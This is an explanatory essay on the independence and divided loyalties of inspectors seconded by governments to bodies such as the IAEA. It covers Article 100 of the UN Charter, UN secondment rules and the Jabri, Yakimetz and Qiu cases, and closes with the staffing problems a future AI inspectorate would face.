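# Vetting and loyalty of international inspectors seconded from national governments

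## Who international inspectors are and why governments lend them

International inspectors check whether states keep the agreements they have signed. They weigh uranium cylinders, take samples, read logbooks and question engineers, then report what they find. The best-known inspectorate, or body of inspectors, belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA had about 275 inspectors around 2020. Governments lend many of the specialists who work in or alongside such bodies. This loan is usually called secondment. A seconded official serves the organization for a fixed time and expects to return to government service afterwards.

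In the late 1990s the US Department of Energy picked Jim Lee as a "national expert" for an IAEA team in Iraq. Lee was a nuclear engineer and department manager at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. The inspectors were still looking for remnants of the nuclear weapons programme that had come to light after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Sandia Lab News' *Our man in Iraq*, Lee spent 67 days there, took part in 60 inspections at 47 sites, and then returned to his department. During one inspection he noticed an object that looked like a sea mine. Inspectors had walked past it for years because Iraqi staff told them it was a laser device. Lee recognized it as a neutron detector, probably part of work on neutron generators, and the team began tracing a whole class of equipment around the country that Iraq should have given up seven years earlier.

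Four parties had a stake in Lee. The IAEA, which he served, needed his expertise and needed other states to believe that his findings were honest. The United States, his home state, had trained him and would get him back with detailed knowledge of Iraqi sites. Iraq, the inspected state, had to open its storerooms, desks and computers to an employee of a foreign weapons laboratory. Austria, the host state, had the smallest stake because Lee only passed through Vienna. It has a larger stake in staff who live there, because it admits them, grants them legal immunities, and has its own reasons to care whether any of them spies.

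### Forms of service

How much pressure any of these parties can put on an inspector depends a good deal on the contract, including who pays the inspector, who can end the job, and who offers the next one.

Governments have the least influence over career staff. At the United Nations, these staff hold open-ended contracts called continuing appointments. Under the United Nations' *Administration of appointments* (2025), a staff member needs five years of continuous service to qualify for one, and the organization must give at least three months' notice to terminate it. The organization pays their salaries from its own budget, and they can stay until retirement.

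Fixed-term staff are paid from the same budget, but their contracts run out. A UN fixed-term appointment lasts up to five years at a time, carries no promise of renewal, and can be ended with 30 days' notice. The IAEA uses contracts of this type. Its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) counted 1,136 regular professional staff on 1 June 2025 and expected 360 of them to leave within seven years, 277 on reaching retirement age and 83 because they were already on their last contract. Those 83 have to find other work in a field with few employers. A biography published by IGCC (2022), a research institute of the University of California, describes an inspector who worked for the IAEA from 1997 to 2002, then moved to Brookhaven National Laboratory, where he built a training course for IAEA inspectors, and later to Los Alamos. An inspector does not have to be on loan from a government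 to take his next job at a government laboratory.

A seconded official has much the same contract, plus a three-party agreement. Under United Nations rules, this agreement confirms that the official is a UN staff member and has the right to return to the government that released him or her. The UN therefore pays the official and can dismiss him or her, but the official has a government job to go back to. Like other UN staff, the official is bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter, which requires independence and forbids taking instructions from any government.

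A cost-free expert works for an international organization while a government pays. The UN calls most such people gratis personnel. The United Nations' *Gratis personnel* (1999) sets out terms that give the organization little control over them. The donor covers salary, benefits and insurance. The experts are not UN staff, although they too must refuse outside instructions. Either side can end the arrangement on one month's notice. If the UN wants to remove someone sooner after a serious breach, it must report the matter to the donor and seek its agreement, but it can bar the person from its premises in the meantime. Once the service ends, the expert may not take a post in the UN Secretariat for six months, so the obvious place to go is back to the donor.

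Experts whom an organization takes on for a single mission have the loosest tie to it. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996), a former inspector in Iraq, described hundreds of weapons experts whom governments had assigned, for two weeks or more at a time, to the teams of the IAEA and of UNSCOM, the UN commission that dealt with Iraq's other banned weapons. A team assembled in Bahrain, flew in to do its work, flew out, wrote its report and disbanded. The home employer usually keeps paying such experts. Because the organization does not employ them, it can send them home or leave them off the next team but cannot fire them from their jobs.

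People also move between these forms, and a loan can start an international career as well as interrupt a national one. Rich Hooper began as a statistician at the Hanford laboratories, part of the US plutonium complex. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, he recalls arriving in Vienna as a cost-free expert in 1982 to work on unreliable surveillance instruments. He went home in 1985, returned in 1988 as head of the IAEA's statistical analysis section, and from July 1991 took part in 15 inspections in Iraq. He later managed the programme that rewrote the agency's approach to inspection.

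### Why organizations borrow

Few people have built a nuclear weapon, and nearly all of them did it in secret for a government. An inspectorate cannot hire people with that experience on the open market, and it cannot easily train its own because no nuclear power wants an international body to teach bomb design.

An episode from the first inspection in Iraq, in May 1991, shows the value of this experience. Inspectors photographed a large plant at Tarmiya, and some came back thinking it was a chemical works with no nuclear purpose. In Vienna, a veteran of the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge sorted the photographs into two piles. He recognised the layout from Oak Ridge and said the Iraqis meant to enrich uranium to about 5 per cent in one building and to a higher level in the other. Former officials in the PNNL interviews recall that Iraq's own account during the third inspection proved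 him right. They were describing a success they were proud of, and nobody keeps a list of the plants that borrowed experts misread. But Lee's neutron detector is a second case of the same kind, and Tucker reached a similar view from his own experience. He argued that at plants with both civilian and military uses, the evidence lies in subtle details that only someone who knows the production process will notice. He added that inspectors who had served on several missions were especially valuable, which is an argument for borrowing the same people repeatedly or for longer.

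Money is the other reason governments lend inspectors. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024) traces the lending to a decision about the IAEA's role. Member states see the agency as a body that carries out inspections, and they have wanted to keep research and development for themselves. The United States set up the first national support programme in 1977, and by January 2024, 23 countries and the European Commission had one. The division of labour still holds. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* describes a regular budget that covers inspections, while the development of new capabilities depends heavily on member states' contributions.

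GAO found that in 2022, the latest year it could examine, cash from member states paid for 35 cost-free experts in IAEA safeguards and 24 junior professional officers, who are younger recruits on similar terms. They were few compared with the inspectors. Their work included nuclear fuel cycle analysis, training and data evaluation, so it could inform the agency's judgements even when they did not visit plants.

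The IAEA's *Cost-Free Experts* (2019) describes three types of contract for experts lent to the agency. A type A expert is legally a staff member. The Director General appoints the expert, the agency pays the salary with the donor's money, and the expert may not take instructions from any government. The first term is one or two years, and the total may not exceed seven. Type B experts are paid directly by the donor and type C experts by both the donor and the agency, and neither may stay longer than three years. The contract type matters most for access to secrets, because an expert in the Department of Safeguards who needs information classed as Safeguards Confidential can have only a type A contract. The agency evidently wants people who see what states tell it in confidence to be at least under its own staff rules.

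Those rules give the donor state considerable influence. It puts forward at least three candidates for a post, the IAEA interviews them and chooses one, and any extension needs the donor's agreement. An expert who wants a third year in Vienna therefore depends on both the IAEA and the donor state. The US rules are stricter. They are set out in *Cost-Free Experts and Junior Professional Officers* (2017) by SSTS, the US body that approves the loans. Recruiters go first to coordinators at the national laboratories and to private firms, and consider only US citizens unless a notice specifies otherwise. Loans are normally limited to five years. The experts may accompany inspections, but they may not act as inspectors or manage anyone.

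The same US rules list four reasons for lending people: to meet short-term needs, to supply specialized knowledge, to raise the skills of the agency's own staff, and to help the agency cope with a tight budget. But in the UN General Assembly's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), member states decided that the UN itself should not seek such people for financial reasons or use them as a substitute for staff. The resolution does not bind the IAEA, which is a separate organization, but the IAEA has an obvious incentive to fill gaps with lent people. In June 2025, 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years before, and the IAEA blamed budget constraints.

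The four reasons don't cover what the lending government gets in return, though some of it is easy to guess. Aaron Powell spent about ten years at MITRE, a contractor to the US government, before he became a cost-free expert in information security at the IAEA. In an interview for Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Meet the People of IAEA Safeguards*, he said he expected the job to make him more competitive for later ones. His next employer, in government or outside it, gains someone who knows how the agency protects its information. This is an ordinary career move and no sign of bad faith, but another member state might reasonably want to know about it.

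Governments can also stop lending experts. On 27 February 2025, the Brookhaven office that recruits the US experts received a partial stop-work order. Howard-McKellar (2025) informed the laboratory in *Resumption of Activities* that the State Department had rescinded the order on 12 March. The order applied to the office's staff, and nothing suggests that it affected experts already in Vienna. Still, the supply of US specialists depended on one office and one government's budget. GAO found that the United States had taken on 105 of the 410 support tasks that the IAEA was tracking in 2022, three times as many as the next contributor.

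### Inspectors for a party and inspectors for an organization

Divided loyalty is a problem only for inspectors who are supposed to serve someone other than their own state, and many inspectors serve their own. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, about thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty relied on everyone knowing whom the inspectors worked for. Each side trusted its own inspectors and treated the other side's as adversaries with a right of entry.

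The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database that shows how common this model is. It covers 99 verification mechanisms (arrangements for checking compliance) in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Two teams analysed it at a research event in April 2026. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari found that the parties inspect each other in 95% of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties, while inspectors from an institution carry out inspections in 47.4% of those in multilateral treaties. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues give the bilateral figure as 58 of 61 mechanisms. They found that in multilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspects in 26%, and an existing outside body inspects in 21%. The first team counted 33 agreements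 and the second 31, but this does not affect the percentages because both used the same 99 mechanisms.

Even with many parties, states have inspected each other slightly more often than they have given the job to an institution. But Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which follow a suspicion of cheating, although they run only about a fifth of all mechanisms. Thirteen is a small number, and the database records what treaties provide for, so it reveals little about how well the inspections went. Institutions probably get this work because other states find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political, which is the reason Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for using institutional inspectors in general. An inspector on loan puts that advantage at risk because, although she formally speaks for the organization, the inspected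 state can cite her nationality and old job to question her neutrality.

### The problem for an AI agreement

No international inspectorate for AI exists. If many states agreed to limits on the most capable models, Andersson Sundén and colleagues would want a new organization with its own inspectors. Chennery and colleagues, using the same data, would start with governments overseeing laboratories under bilateral agreements and build the international body in the longer run. Both approaches need inspectors, but the qualifications for the job conflict. In a survey cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), participants rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification of AI. The paper also says evaluators should have no interest in a particular outcome.

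People who meet both conditions are scarce. Nuclear weapons experts work in state laboratories, so an inspectorate can ask a state to lend them. People who know how to train a frontier AI model work mostly for competing AI companies, and to a lesser extent for governments that would like such models for themselves. Governments already have trouble hiring technical specialists, and companies can pay several times an inspector's salary. Few fields have fiercer competition for talent than AI, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

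The work would bring these people close to the secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes, among other things, that international inspectors watch a developer's staff test a model, but concedes that it may be hard to give them enough access without creating a security risk. Lee's case was easier in this respect because Sandia had little to learn about bomb-making from Iraq. An AI inspector on loan from a rival government, or recently employed by a rival company, might go home to colleagues who could put what she had seen to use the following week.

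## The duty of independence in Article 100 of the UN Charter

International law deals with an inspector's divided loyalty mainly through a promise of independence. Article 100 of the UN Charter sets out this promise in two paragraphs, one for officials and one for governments. The founding treaties of the nuclear and chemical inspectorates repeat most of it.

Under the first paragraph of Article 100, the UN Secretary-General and staff "shall not seek or receive instructions" from any government or other outside authority in the performance of their duties. They must also avoid anything that could reflect badly on their position as international officials "responsible only to the Organization". In the second paragraph, each member state undertakes to respect the "exclusively international character" of these officials' responsibilities and not to seek to influence how they carry them out.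 The United Nations treats the states' undertaking as a corollary of the staff's duty.

The two paragraphs of Article 100 contain four duties. Staff may not seek instructions, so an official who asks his foreign ministry how to word a finding breaks the rule even if he gets no reply. They also may not receive instructions. Read literally, this would put an official in breach whenever an unwanted order arrived from home, and the UN's Staff Regulations use the more workable word "accept". The duty to avoid acts that reflect on one's position is much wider, because an official can breach it without any contact with a government. States must not try to influence staff, and a failed attempt is still a breach.

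Staff also accept these duties personally through the UN oath, which commits them to carry out their functions "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience", to regulate their conduct with only the interests of the UN in view, and not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside source. The International Civil Service Advisory Board's *Report on Standards of Conduct in the International Civil Service* (1954) makes no exception for officials on loan, who are international officials while they serve and in no sense representatives of a government. They keep their political opinions, their right to vote and their ordinary obligations as citizens, such as answering a court summons. If their national and international loyalties conflict, their conduct must follow the international one, and the Board thought anyone who could not accept this had to resign.

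### From the League of Nations to the Charter

Hammarskjöld (1961), then UN Secretary-General, traced the duty of independence to the League of Nations in his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*. The League's Covenant provided for a Secretariat but did not say that it should be international. Sir Maurice Hankey, the Allied Powers' first choice for Secretary-General, planned for nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country. Sir Eric Drummond, who took the job, built a single international staff instead. In a report to the League's Council, Arthur Balfour explained that once appointed, staff members were for the time being servants only of the League, not of their own countries. The League's regulations then banned instructions from governments in words that Article 100 follows almost exactly.

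The Charter added a duty on governments. Hammarskjöld said that the League's experience with German and Italian Fascists had shown how national pressure could weaken international loyalty. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly proposed the article at San Francisco in 1945, and the conference accepted it unanimously. Soon afterwards, in London, a large majority of members rejected a proposal to require a government's consent before the UN hired one of its nationals, because they feared this would let governments put political pressure on the Secretary-General.

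### The clauses for inspectors

The IAEA's version of the duty of independence is in Article VII of its Statute. The version for chemical weapons inspectors is in Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). These two articles and Article 100 differ in a few places.

| | UN Charter, Article 100 | IAEA Statute, Article VII | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII |
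|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Secretary-General and staff | Director General and staff, including guards | Director-General, inspectors and other staff |
| No instructions from | Any government or other outside authority | Any source outside the agency | Any government or other outside source |
| Position to protect | International officials responsible only to the organization | Officials of the agency | International officers responsible only to the Conference and the Executive Council |
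| Secrecy | Nothing in this article | No disclosure of industrial secrets or other confidential information learnt on duty | Nothing in this clause; a separate annex deals with confidentiality |
| Duty of states | Respect the "exclusively international character" of the work; do not seek to influence staff | The same, without the word "exclusively" | The same as the Charter |

The missing "exclusively" in the IAEA Statute probably changes little, since staff may not take instructions from any outside source. The secrecy clause matters more, because an IAEA inspector can break it without taking orders from anyone, just by repeating what she saw in a plant. The clause also explicitly covers industrial secrets, which suits an agency whose inspectors enter other people's factories.

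The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only one of the three that mentions inspectors, and the clearest about whom they answer to. They are responsible to the Conference, in which all member states sit, and to the Executive Council, a smaller body that the Conference elects. Chemical inspectors are therefore independent of each government but not of governments acting together. The convention also allows only citizens of member states to serve, so every inspector's home state has promised not to interfere with the inspector's work.

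### Hammarskjöld's argument and Khrushchev's objection

In September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the UN General Assembly that three people should replace the Secretary-General, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states. He was angry about the UN operation in the Congo, which he thought Hammarskjöld was running for the West. The following spring he told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Lippmann took him to mean that an impartial international civil servant was a fiction. Hammarskjöld was not sure that this summed up the Soviet view accurately, but he had heard the same opinion from non-communists and built his Oxford lecture around it.

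His reply has five steps.

1. International officials must sometimes take a stand on disputed questions, because the Charter allows the Security Council and the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General political tasks. Neutrality cannot mean having no position.
2. Officials have sympathies, interests and ideals of their own, and nobody should ask them to have none.
3. They can know these sympathies well and still prevent them from influencing what they do. Judges have the same professional obligation.
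4. They have something else to act on, namely the Charter, the decisions of the UN's main organs and generally accepted law.
5. Where these give no clear answer, officials can consult member states and report back to the organs. Some personal judgement will remain, and there everything depends on integrity.

Hammarskjöld concluded that an official who works in this way has done his duty and can face the inevitable criticism. If respect for law and truth brings the official into conflict with some government's interest, the conflict is a sign of his neutrality. Two weeks later, Hammarskjöld told a press conference that no man is neutral, but that a man of integrity can take neutral action.

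Both men accepted that officials have convictions, but Khrushchev thought an official could not keep them out of his work, and Hammarskjöld thought he could. If Khrushchev was right, the fair solution is to give each camp its own official and let them bargain, which is similar to Hankey's plan of 1919. Inspectorates have hedged between these views by requiring every inspector to accept the duty of independence while also preferring teams of mixed nationality. That precaution makes more sense if Khrushchev was at least partly right.

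Neither man had much evidence. Hammarskjöld appealed to his own experience, but the Congo was an awkward example for him. The Security Council had told him to assist the country's central government, which then split into rival centres of authority, each with supporters among the member states. The resolution gave him little guidance on which to choose. He relied on an advisory committee of governments with different views, which helps an official find a defensible position but does not prove that the position is neutral.

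His comparison with judges also needs a qualification. Corell (2020), who had been a judge in Sweden before he became the UN's chief lawyer, agreed with it in *The Dag Hammarskjöld Legacy and Integrity in International Civil Service*. But the International Court of Justice does not rely on its members' self-control alone. Under the rules Corell cited, they may not take another professional occupation or decide a case in which they once acted for a party. A seconded inspector may well return to an employer with a direct interest in what he inspected.

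Hammarskjöld said that an official on loan for a year or two is in a different position, psychologically and even politically, from one who does not expect to work for his government again. He wanted some seconded officials for their technical or diplomatic skills, but he warned of serious strain if short-term officials made up more than about a third of the Secretariat. He also advised against giving people on loan assignments in which their nationality might embarrass them or the parties. A later Secretary-General put less weight on permanence. According to the United Nations, he told a General Assembly committee in 1986 that independence depended on answering only to the Secretary-General and on protection from interference, prosecution and worse, and not necessarily on a permanent contract.

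Inspection is in some ways an easier test of Hammarskjöld's standard than the Congo was. An inspector compares the weight of a uranium cylinder with the weight the state declared, and someone else can check the result later. But the standard applies to acts, and a biased inspector can do harm by failing to act. If Jim Lee had wanted to protect Iraq, he could have done so without committing an act that anyone could judge, by walking past the neutron detector as others had done for years.

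### Hard cases

An inspector who volunteers her findings to her country's embassy has neither sought nor received an instruction, so only the vaguer duty to protect her position clearly applies. The IAEA's secrecy clause forbids nuclear inspectors from doing this, at least if the information is confidential. In the 1980s, the UN Staff Regulations barred staff from giving anyone unpublished information they had learnt through their job, unless their duties required it or the Secretary-General had agreed. The International Civil Service Advisory Board also said that officials have no general authority to act as go-betweens for their governments, and that only the head of the organization may ask them to do so.

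The embassy's position is less clear. A diplomat who only listens to the inspector has not obviously tried to influence her, but one who asks her to look behind a particular door next time has. The leak could be valuable even though some of the information would reach the embassy anyway. After a challenge inspection, for instance, the OPCW's Director-General must send the final report to every member state, but an earlier and fuller account could help a government that wants to prepare its response or is more interested in the factory than in the inspectors' finding.

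The United Nations Administrative Tribunal's *Jabri against the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (1986), usually cited as Judgement No. 377, concerned an official who circulated a government's paper among his colleagues. Tarek Jabri ran the Middle East and Arabic unit of the UN's radio and visual services. The General Assembly had asked for a plan to reorganize these services by region, and the department hired a Canadian consultant to write one. Jabri objected in writing. At the end of April 1981, the mission of the Yemen Arab Republic gave him ten or twelve copies of a rival plan. He handed them to colleagues without telling them where the plan came from, praised the plan, and encouraged some of them to promote it among delegations.

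Investigators could not establish how far Jabri had helped Yemen write the plan. The Secretary-General nevertheless found that he had become an "instrument of unauthorized communication between a Delegation and the Secretariat" and gave him a written censure, the mildest penalty available. The Secretary-General thought this too lenient but followed the advice of a disciplinary committee. He rejected the committee's other suggestion, to remove the censure from Jabri's file after six months of good conduct.

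Jabri appealed, arguing that lobbying was common in his service. The Tribunal replied that such a practice, if it existed, would call for severe measures and would not excuse him. It quoted Article 100 and upheld the censure. Nobody had shown that Yemen gave Jabri an order, and he may simply have liked its plan. He was at fault because he hid the paper's origin, did not tell his superiors what he was doing, and promoted a government's proposal that was likely to conflict with the Secretary-General's. The standards of conduct allow staff to give delegations facts and technical help, provided that they inform a superior. Probably the most useful lesson of the case for inspectors is that a technical note from a home laboratory may well improve an inspection, but their colleagues need to know who wrote it.

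In the last and most ordinary case, an inspector finishes his term and returns to his ministry or laboratory, where a colleague from intelligence informally asks him what he saw. Article 100 hardly applies to this conversation, because its first paragraph covers only current staff and its second protects officials from influence only while they discharge their responsibilities. Any protection has to come from a duty of secrecy that continues after he leaves the job. The article does apply if his government told him during his service what to remember. If it told him before he was appointed, a literal reader could argue that he received no instruction while performing his duties, although he would still break his oath by carrying it out.

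### What the article lacks

Article 100 contains no means of detecting a breach. Hammarskjöld accepted that the UN could not have an investigating agency comparable to those of national governments. In Jabri's case, a Yemeni delegate publicly thanked "constructive elements" in the department for their help, and a British delegate complained. The director of Jabri's division had passed a nearly identical paper to his superior two weeks earlier, but he asked for an inquiry only after these speeches. An official who deals with a more discreet government is much less likely to be caught.

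Article 100 provides no penalty for states that violate it. The Administrative Tribunal hears disputes between staff and the organization but cannot decide whether a member state acted lawfully, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1987 in the case of Yakimetz, a seconded Soviet official. The Charter allows the UN to expel a member that persistently violates its principles, but the Security Council must first recommend expulsion, and any permanent member can veto the recommendation. The UN has never expelled a member. Chemical weapons inspectors have slightly stronger formal protection. The clause on their independence belongs to a treaty whose Executive Council can ask a non-compliant state to correct the problem and can refer the matter to the full Conference.

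Article 100 is also weaker for experts who are not staff. The Staff Regulations of the United Nations (2024) define staff as people who work under a letter of appointment. Gratis personnel have no such letter, and the United Nations gives them the status of experts on mission instead. They too must refuse outside instructions, but the promise that member states make in Article 100 mentions only the Secretary-General and the staff, so a donor government has not explicitly promised not to influence its own gratis expert. The same problem affected the specialists whom governments sent to Iraq for a few weeks. The IAEA avoids it for some of its cost-free experts by making them staff members.

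### What the UN has done about breaches

The UN can punish its own staff by censure, suspension without pay, demotion or dismissal. It can also be strict about small things. In 1987 its Legal Counsel advised that a staff member due to receive the French Légion d'honneur for earlier work for his government could accept it only after leaving the organization, and that the Secretary-General had no discretion to allow it sooner. In May 2026, during the campaign to choose the next Secretary-General, staff received another reminder of their duty of impartiality, with a warning that breaches could lead to disciplinary action. IPS News published the reminder.

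The UN has mostly dealt with governments by arguing and protesting, sometimes successfully. In 1952 and 1953, American authorities investigated the loyalty of US citizens on the staff. The UN replied that it would accept evidence from a government but would not dismiss anyone on a government's suspicion alone, because the Secretary-General would then be taking instructions from that government. According to Hammarskjöld, the United States recognized this principle in its own procedures. In the 1980s, the United States restricted how far staff of certain nationalities could travel from New York. The Secretary-General refused to accept different treatment by nationality and continued to arrange official trips for everyone, but he reluctantly advised staff to obey the limits on private travel.

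Some insiders consider this record too timid. Khalil, who had worked in the legal offices of both the UN and the IAEA, argued in *Restoring the Values and Spirit of the International Civil Service* (2019) that the Secretariat had let itself be bullied out of taking principled stands and had failed to protect officials who spoke up. Her essay is a short appeal that names no cases, so it is hard to tell how often governments had got their way. An expert group that reviewed the UN in 1986 had reached a similar but milder conclusion. It found that considerable political and other pressure had harmed the selection of staff, and it asked the Secretary-General to show more leadership.

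The strongest measure against states dates from 1987, after a series of arrests of UN officials. The heads of the UN agencies agreed that if a government detained an official in clear violation of his immunity, and his employer could not fulfil its obligations towards him, the Secretary-General should ask them to suspend all but humanitarian work in that country. The measure was meant for cases of imprisonment, so it does not address a government that quietly gives one of its nationals an order and is obeyed.

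## What ties a seconded official to the home government

A government that controls an official's next job may be able to influence him without ever giving him an order. The terms of secondment create this dependence, and judges have had to decide how much control it gives the home state.

### Secondment in law

The UN's working definition of secondment comes from a 1964 staff case, which the United Nations Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482* restated in 1990. A seconded official is posted away from his own establishment, has the right to return to it when the secondment ends, and keeps his rights to promotion and retirement benefits there while he is away. The competent authorities must put the conditions of the secondment in writing, especially its length, and the government, the organization and the official must all agree to them. UN agencies lend staff to each other on the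 same pattern. In the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Judgment No. UNDT/2015/002* (2015), UNICEF describes such a loan as a tripartite agreement that should not normally exceed two years.

The definition gives the official a right to return. Patricio Ruedas, who ran the UN's administration in the 1980s, made return sound more like a duty. He wrote in a letter to the New York Times, which appears in the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgment No. 333* (1987), that a person on loan goes back to his government "unless that government agrees otherwise". The two versions differ in practice only when the official does not want to return.

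A secondment and any extension of it need the consent of the organization, the home government and the official. A career appointment is a new contract between the organization and the official, so in principle the home government has no say in it. But *Secondment from government service*, an undated UN recruitment manual, requires the UN to hire government employees on secondment unless they can show that they have resigned and that their government has accepted the resignation. A government can therefore keep an official tied to it by not acting on the resignation.

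### The Yakimetz case

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator, worked for the UN from 1969 to 1974. In July 1977 the Soviet mission recommended him for a post in the Russian Translation Service, and the UN offered him five years there "on secondment from the USSR Government". The letter of appointment he accepted did not mention secondment and listed "None" under "Special Conditions". He moved to a planning office in 1981. In December 1982 the UN extended his contract by one year, and he accepted without comment a letter that listed secondment as a special condition.

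On 8 February 1983 the head of Yakimetz's office told him that he intended to ask for a further extension of Yakimetz's contract. The Tribunal later found evidence that, at about this time, the Soviet government had chosen a replacement, wanted Yakimetz to train him, and suggested that Yakimetz go to Moscow to do so. The UN refused him leave. On 9 February he applied for asylum in the United States. The next day he resigned from the Soviet foreign ministry and all his other Soviet posts, and assured the Secretary-General that he wished to go on working under his UN contract.

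The UN put him on special leave with full pay from 1 March and soon barred him from its buildings. It promoted him in June, while he was still barred. In November his chief praised his work and promised to recommend an extension. Two weeks later the personnel office, on instruction from the Secretary-General's office, told him he would not get one. The chief found it "extraordinary" that nobody had consulted him.

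Yakimetz relied on a 1982 General Assembly resolution that entitles staff who have completed five years of good service on fixed-term contracts to "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. The UN replied on 21 December that his position differed from that of most staff because his government had seconded him for one year, and that he could not expect renewal without the involvement of everyone who had made that arrangement. An aide to the Secretary-General told the New York Times that the UN had not extended the contract "because we can't", since Soviet consent was essential and the Soviets had refused. On the day the article appeared, a UN spokesman said Yakimetz was welcome to apply for any post, including his old one. He applied on 9 January 1984 and, by his own account, never received an acknowledgement.

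The issue was whether a government's wishes could decide if the UN kept the official, when he had left that government's service and his own managers wanted him to stay. Nobody argued that the UN had to keep him.

The Tribunal ruled against Yakimetz in June 1984, in Judgement No. 333. It held that he had been on secondment throughout, that he could not end this status by resigning from the Soviet service, and that an extension needed Soviet consent. It held that the Secretary-General was nonetheless free to offer him a career appointment and had to consider doing so. It found that the Secretary-General had considered it, a "plain and simple inference" it drew from a sentence in the December letter about "careful consideration to the issues raised". It criticized the Secretary-General for not telling Yakimetz this clearly and in time. The Tribunal's president added that, in his view, secondment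 also ruled out any other type of appointment unless the government agreed. A vice-president dissented because he thought the Secretary-General's decision rested on fundamental mistakes.

A committee of member states then referred the judgement to the International Court of Justice, which gave its opinion in May 1987. The judges found unanimously that the Tribunal had dealt with the question of whether there was a legal bar to further employment. By eleven votes to three, they found that it had made no error about the Charter. The Court insisted that its role was not to retry the case. It conceded that the Tribunal could have inferred from the officials' public statements that the lack of Soviet consent had counted for more than the Secretary-General admitted. Even if the Tribunal had misjudged this, the mistake would not have concerned the Charter. The United States had asked the Court to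 clarify what secondment means, since international organizations were using it more and more. The Court declined because it could answer both questions before it without doing so.

The Secretary-General had by then told the Tribunal that no legal rule prevented him from reappointing Yakimetz. Legally, then, the home state could veto an extension of the secondment but not a career appointment. This distinction gives an official little protection if the head of the organization can follow the government's wishes and later say that he considered everything.

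### Schwebel's dissent

In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, the American judge found no evidence that the Secretary-General had ever considered Yakimetz for a career post, and a good deal of evidence that he had not. The December letter gave secondment as the reason for refusing, and Yakimetz's application of January 1984 went unanswered. The UN had also kept him out of its headquarters for most of a year, later explaining that it wanted to avoid "potentially disruptive consequences". Schwebel asked how the UN could have seriously considered Yakimetz for a permanent job when it thought that even his eating in the cafeteria might be disruptive.

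Schwebel based his legal argument on the second half of the staff's duty in Article 100, which is to avoid anything that might reflect on their position as international officials. He accepted that the Secretary-General had neither sought nor received Soviet instructions. But he argued that if the Secretary-General treated the lack of Soviet consent as decisive, he had let a government make a decision that belonged to the UN. On this reading, an official can breach Article 100 by deferring to a government that has given him no instructions.

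Schwebel also objected to the Tribunal's suggestion that breaking with one's country casts doubt on one's suitability for international service, arguing that a change of nationality might even show that an official was trying to escape his government's instructions. He endorsed a Canadian government definition of secondment, under which the official makes his services available, the state grants him a right to return to his old job, and the state gains no veto over the UN's staffing decisions.

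Schwebel's account of the facts is more convincing. The Court cited no record that Yakimetz had received consideration, and the aide's explanation directly contradicts the claim that he had. Knox (1991), in *Qiu v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*, called the Court's opinion poorly reasoned. A British and a Norwegian judge also dissented, so the criticism did not come only from Schwebel, an American, and Knox, who worked for the US State Department, both of whom might be suspected of siding with a Soviet defector.

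### Qiu and the test of a real secondment

Three years after the Court's opinion, the Tribunal took a much firmer line in the case of Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao. The three had trained on a UN course at the Beijing Institute of Foreign Languages and joined the UN in 1984 as verbatim reporters, who produce the word-for-word record of meetings. Their five-year letters of appointment stated that they were on secondment from the Government of China. In the spring and early summer of 1989, their department recommended them for probationary appointments, the usual first step to a career. In August, the UN instead asked China to extend the secondments by two years. China agreed to extend them only until the end of December and announced that it would name successors.

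By then the Chinese government had crushed the student demonstrations in Beijing. Qiu and Yao had joined protests against the crackdown, and all three men wrote that they were afraid to go back. Meanwhile, Chinese diplomats telephoned the UN's director of staff administration and approached him in conference rooms to insist that Chinese language staff continue to rotate. In December the UN turned the three men down.

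The Tribunal examined the jobs from which Qiu, Yao and Zhou had supposedly been seconded. Qiu had taught in a school and worked for an export company, Yao had taught English, and Zhou had gone straight from university to the institute. The UN could not produce an agreement with China on the terms of the secondments or a description of any posts to which the three could return. The Tribunal concluded that they had never been on genuine secondment, despite what their letters stated. It held that "secondment is an objective situation" and that neither the UN, nor a government, nor the staff can invoke one that does not exist. The UN therefore had no reason to ask for China's permission, and it violated Article 100 by acting on China's refusal.

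The ruling on career appointments went further, because it also covers people whose secondment is valid. The Tribunal did not object to rotation as long as it was based on proper secondments and did not rule out career appointments. The Secretary-General could consult governments and consider the needs of a training programme, but the Tribunal found that he had simply adopted the Chinese mission's position, which he was not entitled to do. The UN argued that Chinese delegates had to be confident that reporters would record their words fairly, and that political hostility among colleagues would disrupt the service. The Tribunal took the first concern seriously but noted that nobody, including China, had ever complained about the three men's work, and wrote that they were "being tried for their imputed intentions".

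It ordered the UN to give them career appointments or pay each of them three years' salary, a year more than its normal maximum. According to Knox, they got the appointments.

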